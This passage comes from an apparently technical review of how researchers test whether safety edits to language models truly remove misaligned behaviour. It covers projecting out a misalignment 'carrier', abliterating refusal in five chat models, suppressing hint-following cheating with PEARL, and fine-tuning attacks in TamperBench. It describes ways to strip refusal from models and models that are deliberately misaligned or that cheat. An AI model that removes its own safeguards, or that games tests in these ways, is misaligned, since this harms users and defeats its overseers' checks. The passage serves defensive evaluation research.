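The linear example can also produce the observed slope ratio of 1.21 if $r$ is about −0.19. In that case, layers 24 and 30 would each have been cancelling 19% of the carrier strength that reached them, and the edit would have stopped this cancellation.

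*Every Ablation Is a Dose* found parts of language models that behave rather like this. The researchers asked four chat models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether short statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false twin that differed only in the attribute it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons (the core) carried 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers then varied the core's signal along a scale $\lambda$, from 1 (its normal value) through 0 (no information about which twin it was) to −1 (the value for the other twin). At each setting they measured how much some later direction $r$ contributed to the correct verdict, and fitted a straight line:

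$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Of the 81 directions that the core could reach, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had a negative slope, so they opposed the core's signal, and the researchers call them counterweights. The other 16 passed the signal on. Lines fitted at three settings also predicted the results at two held-out settings, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

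Researchers had often described such compensation as a network repairing itself after damage. The straight lines suggest instead that counterweights always oppose the signal in proportion to its strength, and that deleting the signal removes this opposition. If some of Nadaf's six matrices contained counterweights to the carrier, deleting their output would make the model more sensitive to an injection, but nobody has looked for counterweights there. The evidence for counterweights comes from one task with one-word answers, and the researchers chose directions whose effect on the vocabulary was easy to interpret, so 52 to 16 is not an estimate of how common counterweights are in general.

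Counterweights also make deletion experiments harder to interpret. In one such experiment, Nadaf deleted the carrier from a misaligned organism as it wrote its answers, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.9% to 17.7%, a 36% reduction (95% interval: 17 to 52%). Deleting a random subspace of the same size left the share at 28.2%. The carrier therefore contributes to the trained organism's behaviour, but nearly two-thirds of the misalignment remained without it.

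The obvious explanation is that the organism has other routes to misbehaviour. Nadaf also considers whether deletion at this stage is weaker than deletion throughout training, which prevented the misalignment entirely. Some evidence supports this. Nadaf reports that Soligo and colleagues took a direction from a misaligned model and deleted it at every layer, which reduced misalignment from 17% to 0.25%. Deleting it at a single layer reduced the rate to 4%. Nadaf deleted the carrier at three layers, so the other layers could write it back. Released counterweights might also account for part of the remainder, since they would offset some of what the deletion removed.

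If other routes exist, a certificate based on the carrier covers only the carrier route. An edit could make injection along the carrier very difficult, and a trained organism could still misbehave by another route.

### The other weight edits

Nadaf tried two companion edits and read their effects without injecting anything, so the bypass argument does not apply to them.

Nadaf tested whether a general disposition to misbehave can be separated from the ability to portray a bad character. Nadaf extracted a direction for the disposition by having the model read the same text as a misaligned and as an aligned assistant. To extract the villain directions, Nadaf contrasted quoting a villain with quoting a neutral character, using a helpful-assistant framing in both cases. Removing the overlap with the villain directions left 98.6 to 99.4% of the disposition direction, so the two looked separate.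 Nadaf then projected the remaining disposition direction out of the untouched model's six writers. A selective edit should have lowered the margin for misaligned answers more than the margin for playing a convincing villain. Instead, the misalignment margin fell by 0.233 nats and the villain margin by 0.460. The difference, which Nadaf calls selectivity, was −0.227, with an interval from −0.838 to 0.347.

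This does not rule out a selective effect. The misalignment margin used 195 readings from only 75 different prompts, and the villain margin used 120 readings from 24 items. When Nadaf repeated the analysis by prompt, the interval became too wide to exclude an effect of the size chosen in advance as interesting.

The other companion edit deleted the carrier, about 0.3% of each change, from the weight changes behind three misaligned organisms. In two of the three, preference for the bad advice the organism had been trained to give fell by more than its general misalignment did. An edit this small is weak evidence of what a larger one would do, and deleting a random component of equal size also moved the misalignment margin in two organisms.

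These results suggest that the certificate's conclusion is right, even if its injection arm could hardly have come out differently. Projecting directions out of a few writer matrices has so far changed the margin by fractions of a nat, while a change of 4 nats counts as a return of the behaviour. But the evidence is narrower than three failed edits might suggest, because all three used the same operation to project directions found in the activations out of the writer matrices. Nadaf therefore treats their agreement as a single result about one basis, meaning one way of choosing which directions in the weights to edit.

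Nadaf names two other bases. One is the write core, a set of eight directions taken from the weight changes of the three organisms. In an ordinary harmful fine-tune, 17.1% of the squared size of the writers' change lay in this core, about a hundred times the share expected by chance. Blocking changes along the core during training lowered the misalignment margin by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 for eight random directions, but it also lowered the villain margin from 9.31 to 3.50. Nadaf never edited the write core after training, which would be the obvious next repair to try.

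The remaining basis comes from a gradient, and Nadaf never built it. For a prompt $x$ and weights $\theta$, the strength of the carrier at layer $\ell$ is

$$r_\ell(\theta) = \hat{u}_\ell^\top h_\ell(\theta; x),$$

and $\nabla_\theta r_\ell$ shows how each weight in the model affects it. One backward pass per prompt would compute this. The gradient would include the earlier layers that the six-matrix edit missed, so it is a much better guide to stopping the model from producing the carrier. It would not solve the bypass problem, however. The strength at layer 30 depends only on weights up to layer 30, and the injection there enters after all of them.

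### What kind of edit could pass

To pass the injection test, an edit has to change how the later layers respond. The most direct way would be to project the carrier out of every matrix that reads the stream after the injection, including the final output matrix, by replacing each such matrix $R$ with $R(I - UU^\top)$. Injecting the carrier would then have no effect, so the slope would be zero. This would still be a rather shallow removal, because a tester could inject what the later layers previously produced in response to the carrier. It might also do a lot of damage, because the carrier overlaps heavily with the model's default assistant character.

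Some evidence on which edits resist re-insertion comes from image classifiers. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, applied 12 methods for making a vision transformer forget one class, such as birds. They identified the features that marked the class using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation vector into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then shifted those features in the edited model toward their values in the original model, overshooting by a factor of ten. In a model trained with random labels to forget birds, this raised accuracy on birds from 0% to 100%. In a model edited with EU-K, a method that resets whole layers, accuracy stayed at 0% wherever they made the change.

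Jang and colleagues take the EU-K result as evidence of deletion. It also fits the bypass argument, since a reset layer may no longer respond to the old features as it did before. In that case the injection would fail even if the information was still present in the layers before the reset.

### Testing the test on a known removal

A positive control here is a model known to lack the behaviour. If the certificate does not report a removal in that model, its finding of suppression elsewhere means little. Nadaf reports no such control. The random direction shows that some injections fail to restore the behaviour, but nothing shows that the test can detect an edit that did remove it. Nadaf did run this kind of check before measuring how sharply the model's loss curves along the persona directions. The fitting procedure returned exponents of 2.00 and 4.00 for artificial curves whose true exponents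 were 2 and 4.

Two studies of unlearning show why the missing control matters. In their image experiments, the closest Jang and colleagues came to a known removal was retraining a classifier from its pretrained checkpoint without any birds. The retrained classifier recognised no birds by itself, but it failed the re-insertion test: re-insertion raised its accuracy to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. Jang and colleagues attribute this to general features left over from pretraining. The injection may instead have supplied the answer, because the injected values came from a model that had recognised the bird.

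Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, ran this check on their own certificate. They taught small language models two sets of invented facts and tried to remove one set. They also trained reference models on the same material without that set. The certificate required a model to show no leftover knowledge of the removed facts, keep the other facts, and return close to its earlier state when taught the removed facts again. The reference models passed in only 1 of 45 combinations of model and random seed. They usually passed the check for leftover knowledge (43 of 45) but failed the other two requirements, whose fixed thresholds were too strict even for models that had never seen the removed facts. Without the reference models, Yang and Yeung might have blamed the unlearning methods for a fault in the certificate.

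A control for Nadaf's test is harder to find, because Qwen seems to have had the carrier before anyone trained it to misbehave. A tester could instead teach one copy of a model a new misbehaviour that appears only after a rare trigger, and train a second copy on the same data without the trigger examples. Neither copy would misbehave on ordinary prompts, so both would need an injection to make them do so. If the second copy needed no larger a dose than the first, the test could not detect removal even in this simple case.

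### When the output rises but the behaviour has not returned

A re-insertion test also needs to check that what came back is the behaviour itself. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, show how this can go wrong in a network small enough to trace completely. Their autoencoder compresses 16 input features into four numbers and reconstructs all 16. They gave two features, A and B, opposite directions in the compressed space, then trained the network to stop reconstructing B while keeping the compression fixed.

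Samanta and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that an input containing B gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The suppressed networks averaged 0.505. Restoring a single number, the bias on B's output, raised this to 0.815. The signal for B was still present in the suppressed networks, but below the level at which the output switches on. The researchers point out that the signal was guaranteed to survive because they had kept the compression fixed. The later layers in Nadaf's defended model survived for the same reason.

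Another patch, which replaced B's score with its absolute value, also raised the output. But the AUROC was 0.159, far worse than chance, because the network's output for B was now highest when only A was present. A tester who looked only at inputs containing B would have called this a recovery.

Nadaf's margin can mislead in a similar way, because an injection that flattens the model's predictions can raise it. To check for this, the certificate could include pairs of harmless answers in which the model strongly prefers one, perhaps because the other is clumsy or off the subject. If the injection moved those margins toward the less likely answer by as much as it raised Nadaf's, the rise would be poor evidence that the behaviour had returned.

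A failed recovery does not prove deletion either. When Samanta and colleagues let the compression change during suppression, B's contribution shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias did not recover B (AUROC 0.501). A linear classifier on the four compressed numbers did little better (0.511). A more flexible classifier built from decision trees still detected B (0.722), although adding a little noise reduced it to chance. Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models behave the same way, but a re-insertion test that tries one direction per layer could miss a weak, nonlinear trace like this one, and further training might build on it.

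## Retraining the edited model and measuring what returns

Nadaf's certificate involves no training, so an edited model could pass it and still regain the behaviour the first time somebody fine-tuned it. Checking for this takes a separate test, reactivation training, in which the tester trains the edited model further and measures what returns.

Glass and colleagues ran such a test on a larger scale than Nadaf's, with five models and 20 training runs. They removed refusal, so the edited model helps with harmful requests, and the test checks whether refusal returns. The same logic applies to an unwanted behaviour, but the result may not carry over, because ordinary chat data contain some refusals and probably far fewer examples of reckless advice. This section uses "edited" and "unedited" because "defended" is an odd word for a model that has lost its refusals.

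### Five models, two edits and two kinds of training

The models were three Llamas from Meta, Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B, all open chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In one copy of each, Glass and colleagues edited out refusal. In another they made the answers shorter by strengthening a direction for brevity, which turns the minus sign of the projection edit into a plus:

$$W \leftarrow W + a\, d d^\top W.$$

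The factor $a$ sets the strength. With a minus sign and $a = 1$, the formula is the full projection edit, which removed the refusal direction at every layer of the three Llamas. For Qwen and SOLAR, a search set a separate strength for each layer, based on how few refusals remained and how little the model changed on harmless prompts. Those two edits weaken the refusal direction but can leave part of it in place.

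Each edited model then went through two kinds of training separately. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce supplied answers. Glass and colleagues used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, in 1,024 steps of 256 examples. They estimate that one example in a thousand is a refusal, so the training data would include roughly 260 refusals, or one every four steps.

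The other kind was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model writes answers and a reward model, trained to predict human preferences, scores them. The training ran for about 420 steps on prompts from a dataset made by the AI company Anthropic. Some of the prompts were harmful, and the reward model gave low scores to answers that complied with them.

Both kinds of training could change every weight in the model. Many developers instead train only a small add-on (a LoRA adapter), but Glass and colleagues wanted to test the edit under the hardest conditions.

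### How much of the edit's effect survives

To measure refusal, Glass and colleagues gave each model the same 100 harmful prompts before the edit, after the edit and after the training. Each model always picked its most probable next token, for up to 100 tokens, and a judge model labelled each answer as refusal or compliance. The judge's labels matched the results of a simple search for refusal phrases on 92.4% of 3,000 answers from all models and stages. Most disagreements came from answers that opened with a warning and then complied, which the phrase search counted as refusals.

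Behavioural preservation is the share of the edit's effect that is left after training:

$$\mathcal{P} = \frac{R_{\text{unedited}} - R_{\text{retrained}}}{R_{\text{unedited}} - R_{\text{edited}}},$$

where $R$ is the refusal rate. A value of 1 means that the whole effect survived, and 0 means that the model refuses as often as it did before the edit. Qwen3-14B refused 99% of the prompts at first, 12% after the edit and 86% after supervised fine-tuning, so

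$$\mathcal{P} = \frac{0.99 - 0.86}{0.99 - 0.12} = \frac{0.13}{0.87} \approx 0.15.$$

The fine-tuning had cost the edit about 85% of its effect. The refusal rates for all five models were:

| Model | Unedited | Edited | Edited, then fine-tuned | Edited, then RLHF | Unedited, then fine-tuned | Preservation after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
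| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.79 | −0.04 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.94 | 0.31 |

Supervised fine-tuning brought back most of the refusals on average, and RLHF brought back almost none. With 100 prompts, the 95% interval around a rate near 50% extends about ten points either way, so the differences among the three Llamas after fine-tuning are not very reliable, but the gap between the Llamas and the other two models is larger. Retraining reversed more of the edit in Qwen and SOLAR, the two models that had received the weaker, layer-by-layer version. Perhaps that version left enough of the old refusal signal for training to build on. Qwen and SOLAR also differ from the Llamas in size and origin,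 though, so results from these two models aren't enough to confirm that explanation.

Each of these figures comes from one training run. Glass and colleagues repeated one condition five times and got refusal rates between 0.13 and 0.16. But that condition was RLHF on Qwen, where training hardly changed anything, and supervised fine-tuning may vary much more. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* that three runs of the same model on the same data differed in harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

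### What the unedited control can tell

The column for unedited models after fine-tuning is the control. Without it, a tester cannot tell whether a change is related to the edit or whether the training would have caused it in any model.

Training can greatly increase or reduce how often a model refuses. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight unedited chat models on harmless data, and in 84 of the 138 resulting models, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. One of the eight was Llama-3.1-8B, which Glass and colleagues also used. Its compliance rose from 0.7% to between 53% and 84% when Cao and colleagues trained all its weights on ordinary instruction data. If the data in a reactivation test had this effect, an edited model would keep complying, and the edit would look durable even though the training itself had worked against refusal.

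Glass and colleagues found that fine-tuning slightly raised the unedited models' average refusal rate, from 90% to 94%. They conclude that the fine-tuning reversed the edit's effect rather than just making every model refuse. The control supports this less well than it seems to, because four of the five unedited models already refused at least 96% of the prompts and had almost no room to refuse more. The fifth, SOLAR, did have room, and its rate rose from 60% to 79%.

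SOLAR also shows why the calculation should include the control. After the same training, the unedited SOLAR refused 79% of the prompts and the edited one refused 62%. The gap between them was 17 points, down from 56 before training, so by this measure 30% of the edit's effect survived. SOLAR's preservation of −0.04, in contrast, suggests that none of it did. The same calculation for all five models gives an average of 38%, a little above the 31% in the table.

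Glass and colleagues do not report refusal rates for unedited models after RLHF, so it is unclear whether the edit survived because it resists this kind of training or because the training did little to encourage refusal. The second explanation is plausible because RLHF can only reinforce answers that the model writes, and the edited Llama-3.1-8B refused about one harmful prompt in a hundred. The RLHF also used different data, fewer steps and a learning rate ten times lower, so Glass and colleagues warn against attributing the difference in results to the training method.

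The unedited model also can't be used to compare how much training refusal takes, since it already refuses. A fairer comparison would be a similar model that had never learned to refuse, trained on the same OpenOrca examples, but Glass and colleagues had no such model. If it still refused very little after 1,024 steps, the edited models' quick recovery would show that the edit had left most of what a model needs to refuse. If it also reached 0.61, the edited models might have learned to refuse from scratch.

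### Brevity as a comparison

The brevity edit helps show whether fine-tuning weakens any edit or only one that the training data contradict. OpenOrca contains few examples that directly contradict brevity. The edit shortened the average answer from 107.8 tokens to 60.7, and after supervised fine-tuning the average was 68.6. Preservation averaged 0.73, more than twice the figure for refusal. After RLHF, preservation averaged 1.03. The unedited models still averaged 95.9 tokens after the same RLHF, so the edit accounts for the short answers.

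Glass and colleagues conclude that an edit fades when later training works against it. The averages fit this conclusion better than the individual models do. Three Llama models kept all of their brevity or became briefer still, while SOLAR lost the whole effect and went back to 128.2 tokens. Qwen kept only 0.29 of the effect, but its answers were already so short that the loss was about ten tokens. There is no control for brevity under supervised fine-tuning, so training on OpenOrca may make any SOLAR model give long answers, edited or not. Glass and colleagues did not run the most direct test, which would vary only the share of refusals in the training data.

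### Looking for the edit in the weights

If refusal came back because training had undone the edit, the edited matrices should have moved back towards their old values. Glass and colleagues checked this in two ways. The vector recovery ratio compares how strongly a writer matrix writes along the direction $d$ at each stage:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert d^\top W_{\text{retrained}} \rVert - \lVert d^\top W_{\text{edited}} \rVert}{\lVert d^\top W_{\text{unedited}} \rVert - \lVert d^\top W_{\text{edited}} \rVert}.$$

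It is 0 if the matrix writes no more along $d$ than it did just after the edit, and 1 if it writes as strongly as before the edit. The reversal fraction asks how much of the edit the training cancelled. With $E = W_{\text{edited}} - W_{\text{unedited}}$ for the edit and $U = W_{\text{retrained}} - W_{\text{edited}}$ for the change made by training,

$$\text{rev} = -\frac{\langle U, E \rangle}{\lVert E \rVert^2},$$

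where $\langle U, E \rangle$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the products.

The two measures can disagree, as the matrix from the two-dimensional example shows. Before the edit, $u^\top W = (2, 3)$, so the matrix writes 2 units along $u$ for each unit of its first input and 3 for each unit of its second. The edit changes this pattern to $(0, 0)$. Suppose training then changes it to $(0.2, 0.3)$. This is a tenth of the old pattern, so both measures are 0.10. If training changes it to $(0.3, -0.2)$ instead, the pattern has the same length, so $\rho$ is still 0.10. But it is at right angles to the old pattern, so the reversal fraction is $(0.3 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 3)/13 = 0$. The matrix writes along $u$ again, but in response to a different combination of inputs, and training has reversed none of the edit.

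The real models were close to the second case. The recovery ratio averaged 0.004 over the 20 runs and never reached 0.02. The reversal fraction averaged 0.09% and never exceeded 0.79%. Training changed the weights 2.9 times as much along $d$ as along random directions. But in the six runs with a full projection edit, the new pattern had an average cosine of only 0.071 with the old one, where 0 means perpendicular.

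Across the 20 runs, the recovery of behaviour and the recovery ratio had a correlation of 0.23, which is not significant (p = 0.32). This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with 20 runs the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.61. Moreover, the run with the largest reversal, SOLAR after supervised fine-tuning, also had the largest return of behaviour. The small size of the reversal is much stronger evidence, since SOLAR regained its full original refusal rate while training cancelled less than one hundredth of the edit.

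These two measures cover only the attention output and MLP down-projection matrices. Training could have changed the matrices that read from the residual stream so that they respond more strongly to any remaining trace of the direction. This seems most likely in Qwen and SOLAR, where the edit left some of the direction behind. The behaviour would then recover through the old direction with the edit still in place, and neither measure would show the change.

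### Why an intact edit is not a lasting defence

Checking the weights cannot show that an edit will last, because the edited matrices can still write along every direction the edit did not remove. Further training can use those directions and the rest of the network to restore the behaviour.

One of Nadaf's training experiments suggests the same for misalignment. During a harmful fine-tune of the writer matrices, Nadaf removed the component of every gradient along the carrier, so that training could not change what the matrices wrote in those directions. The model still gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time, compared with 26.7% without the filter. This shows that training can produce the behaviour without changing the weights along the directions that the certificate's edit deletes. The experiment differs somewhat from retraining an edited model, because the original matrices could still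 write along the carrier.

Developers can also deliberately train a model to rebuild refusal. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, fine-tuned models to refuse while deleting the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens, which lowered the success rate of attacks by about 95%. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, repeated the process ten times. In each round they found a direction that controlled refusal, deleted it along with all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse anyway. When they then deleted all ten directions from Llama-3 8B, attacks still succeeded only 1% of the time.

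Both methods used far more examples of refusal than OpenOrca seems to contain (5,000 harmful prompts in Coalson and Hong's case). They show that a model can learn to refuse without a given direction, but not that Glass and colleagues' models did so. One possible reason that some 260 refusals were enough is that the edited models still recognised harmful requests and only had to relearn to act on this. Cao and colleagues found something similar in models whose refusals had weakened through fine-tuning. Linear classifiers fitted to the original models still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at the request's last token after fine-tuning, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. Cao and colleagues point out that this shows what information the model's states contain, not whether the model uses it, and none of their models had a projection edit.

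### Testing whether the old direction still matters

Glass and colleagues suspect that the old direction no longer governs the recovered refusals, but they did not test this. They could have deleted the old direction again while the retrained model was running. This test would reveal little about the Llamas, because their writer matrices hardly write along that direction any more. With almost nothing to delete, refusal would probably continue whatever was producing it. The test would be more useful for Qwen and SOLAR. If their refusals disappeared, that would show that the retrained models still depend on what the edit left behind.

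Re-extraction from the retrained model can tell more. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, used a procedure that would fit this case. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in a row and extracted the refusal direction anew after each one, from the average difference between 112 harmful and 112 harmless prompts. They compared it with the original direction by cosine, deleted it from the stream, and measured refusal again on 60 harmful prompts that had played no part in the extraction. With $R$ for the refusal rate before the deletion and $R_{\text{del}}$ for the rate after it, the dependence on the new direction is

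$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{R_{\text{del}}}{R}.$$

Suppose a retrained model refuses 60% of the prompts, but only 6% after the tester deletes its new direction. Then $\Delta$ is 0.9, so refusal depends mostly on that direction, and a developer could try removing it with another projection edit. If the rate fell only to 54%, $\Delta$ would be 0.1, and a second edit of the same kind would achieve little.

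The cosine between the old and new refusal directions is less useful after a projection edit than it was for Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, whose models had not been edited this way. If a model's matrices cannot write along the old direction, the new direction will be at nearly a right angle to it, even if nothing else about refusal has changed. It would be better to also extract a direction from the edited model before retraining and compare it with the one that governs refusal afterwards. If the two match closely, the retrained model is probably using an existing signal again. A poor match would suggest that it has learned a new one.

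A low $\Delta$ also has more than one explanation. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed examples of refusal into Llama's training, then extracted a new refusal direction from the trained model and deleted it. The model kept most of its refusals. They had searched at one fixed layer and deleted one direction, so refusal may have depended on several directions or on one that was clearer at another layer. Refusal may also not depend on a direction at all. Coalson and Hong found ten directions in Llama-3 8B, and the model kept refusing after all ten were removed, even though the last five were almost inactive on harmful prompts. They suspect that the later rounds of training had produced nonlinear mechanisms, which a search for directions cannot find.

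## Choosing the data and amount of retraining

A claim that a suppressed behaviour "survives retraining" means little without the type and amount of training data. He et al. taught a model to cheat on multiple-choice questions, then trained it to stop, which lowered its cheating rate from 70.3% to 5.9%. Retraining the suppressed model on 500 examples of cheating raised the rate only to 7.5%, but 2,000 examples raised it to 35.5%, undoing nearly half of the reduction. Retraining it instead on 6,000 examples of unrelated mathematics and code nearly doubled the rate, to 11.1%.

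### Retraining on the data that caused the behaviour

He and colleagues built the cheating model from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, using 2,000 exam questions. Four in five came with a hint at a wrong answer, such as a line of grading code or a professor's opinion, and the model learned to follow the hint. The cheating rate is the share of questions, among those a model gets right without a hint, on which the hint changes its answer to the wrong one suggested.

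To suppress the cheating, they took 1,000 new questions with hints and paired each with sound reasoning and the correct answer. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on these responses as they are. Prefix-SFT takes the first part of a cheating answer, adds a sentence that changes course, and trains the model on the correct reasoning that follows. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model write several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

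PEARL, the method He and colleagues propose, extends GRPO by changing where the model starts writing. It saves cheating answers from the organism, cuts them off at random points, and has the model continue from there as well as from the bare question. Within each group of continuations, an answer with reward $r_i$ gets the training weight

$$A_i = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},\, -2,\, 2\right),$$

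where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean reward and standard deviation. Once a model has mostly stopped cheating, its answers to the bare question all earn about the same reward, and there is little left to learn from them. If it has to continue a half-finished cheating answer, it sometimes recovers and sometimes doesn't, so training can reinforce the recoveries.

These are the cheating rates for GPT-OSS-20B, in per cent:

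| Suppression method | Before retraining | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 7.5 | 35.5 | 11.1 |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4 | 9.5 | 35.4 | not reported |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 9.4 | 36.3 | 12.4 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 5.8 | 21.8 | 4.1 |

Each figure averages three runs of only about 115 questions each, so PEARL's 2.0% is two or three questions per run. The differences at 2,000 examples are much larger than that.

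The original GPT-OSS-20B, which He and colleagues had not trained to cheat, had a cheating rate of 26.1%. All four methods brought the rate well below this, so they did more than undo the training to cheat. Even after retraining on 2,000 cheating examples, the PEARL model cheated less than the original. If "restored" means back to the original model's rate, this amount of retraining restored cheating for the other three methods but not for PEARL.

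PEARL did not always last longest. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, PEARL and supervised fine-tuning both had cheating rates of about 7.5% after retraining on 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000 the fine-tuned model cheated less. He and colleagues think this is because the fine-tuning data targeted the hints directly. If so, this result is a poor guide to faults whose trigger nobody knows.

A low rate of the behaviour can also result from damage to the model. Gradient ascent, which trains the model away from its old cheating answers, left Qwen3-4B with a cheating rate of 0.6%. But the model answered only 0.7% of questions with a hint correctly, so it had lost the ability to do the task. A durability test should therefore measure accuracy as well as the behaviour.

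### Retraining on unrelated data

The unrelated data were 3,000 mathematics and 3,000 coding problems with worked solutions, similar to what a user might train on to improve a model's reasoning. These problems don't teach hint-following, so a rise in cheating after training on them is better evidence that some of the old behaviour survived than a rise after training on cheating examples, which could teach the behaviour from scratch.

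Even so, the rise from 5.9% to 11.1% has two possible explanations. The model may have retained what it learned about cheating, or reasoning practice may have weakened its new resistance to hints, so that it was drifting back towards the original 26.1%. One could distinguish these by giving the same suppression training to a model that had never learned to cheat, then training it on the same 6,000 problems. The published results don't include this control.

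Unrelated training can also improve a model. GRPO without initial supervised fine-tuning had left Qwen3-4B with a cheating rate of 74.8% and only 25.1% accuracy on questions without hints. After further training on the reasoning problems, its cheating rate fell to 5.2% and its accuracy rose to 50.8%.

The second organism, GPT-OSS-20B trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, gave misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions 29.5% of the time. There was no cue to target, so He and colleagues suppressed this behaviour using 500 general safety questions with good answers. The effect of retraining depended on the data. Retraining on the unrelated problems lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 3.62% to 0.88% in the model suppressed by supervised fine-tuning. Retraining on insecure code raised the average rate from 3.83% to 14.82% in models suppressed the same way. A developer who tested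 only with the unrelated problems would conclude that supervised fine-tuning had removed the behaviour.

Which data to use depends on who might retrain the model. If a company keeps the weights and lets customers fine-tune on their own material, retraining on unrelated data is a fair first test, although some customers' data may resemble the original bad examples. Anyone can train an open-weight model on anything, so its developer also needs to test with data targeted at the removed behaviour.

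The description should also include the training method. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code in two ways, for 750 steps each. Training a small LoRA adapter produced 3.4% misaligned answers, and training all the weights produced 0.3%. A defence tested with the second method would appear to work perfectly, but the undefended model would hardly have misbehaved either. Training all the weights is not generally safer, since the same model gave about 19% misaligned answers when trained this way on bad medical advice.

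### Counting the training

Studies report training in examples, steps or epochs (passes through the data), and the three are easy to confuse. The insecure-code test by He and colleagues used up to 18,000 examples, counting three passes through the same 6,000. At 128 examples per step, that is about 141 steps. The refusal test by Glass and colleagues took 1,024 steps of 256 examples. Neither the number of examples nor the number of steps is enough on its own to describe the training, because a step on 128 examples changes a model differently from a step on eight.

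The table of cheating rates shows why testing after a single amount of retraining is not enough. At 500 examples, or about four steps, all four methods looked durable, but at 2,000 examples three of them had rates above 35%. It is more useful to know where the rate starts to climb, which a tester can find with little extra compute by saving the model at several points during one long run, as He and colleagues did. With separate runs of different lengths, differences between the runs would add noise to the curve.

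A flat curve can be misleading for another reason. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon generated almost nothing that used the other half, but when given a passage that did, they could still use it to predict what came next.

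To measure what remained inside, Luo and colleagues took a sequence $x$ and replaced one kept rule with a deleted rule of the same meaning, giving $x'$. They then compared the model's internal vectors for the two sequences:

$$q = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{h}(x)\cdot\hat{h}(x')\big],$$

where $\hat{h}$ is a standardised vector with $d$ entries. A value near 1 means that the model treats the two versions as equivalent. It stayed near 1 long after the deleted rules had vanished from the output, and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps. Luo and colleagues found a similar delay in a model trained on text in two languages and then fine-tuned on one.

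The two changes also depend differently on the learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of each training step:

$$t_{\text{output}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{internal}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}.$$

If the learning rate is ten times lower, the model's output takes ten times as many steps to change, and its internals take a hundred times as many. Two runs of equal length can therefore suppress a behaviour equally well but leave different amounts of it inside the model.

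This is a reason to distrust short suppression runs. The supervised fine-tuning that reduced cheating took about 94 steps of 32 examples each. If large chat models behave like these small ones, that may be enough to change the answers but not the representations behind them. Step counts don't carry over between models, so a tester would have to check, for example by saving the model after 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps and repeating the search for the carrier at each point.

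### How hard the tester tries

A budget also includes the number of attempts. He and colleagues repeated their retraining at a quarter of the usual learning rate and at five times that rate. The order of the methods mostly stayed the same, but at the highest rate, retraining on 2,000 cheating examples badly weakened every method. They call this a destabilised regime, but an attacker could still use it if the resulting model worked.

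Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use both ideas in *TamperBench*, a benchmark for attacks on refusal. They attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, trying 40 training configurations for each pair of model and attack. For each pair, they kept the configuration whose answers scored highest for harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, among those that left the model with at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test. Without that limit, some of the attacked models complied with harmful requests but had lost much of the ability that would make their answers dangerous.

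Every model's score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack, including the scores of five versions of Llama-3-8B that their developers had trained specifically to resist attacks. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review by Casper and colleagues, who found that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training steps. When other researchers test the defences, the best withstand several hundred. PEARL's 141 steps on insecure code are fewer than that, so its low rates there are a good start but not yet evidence of resistance to a determined attacker.

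Some of the 40 configurations will look harmful by luck, so a tester who picks the worst result should give the comparison model the same 40 tries. Otherwise the defended model could seem easier to corrupt only because the tester tried more configurations on it.

### Defences that act during training

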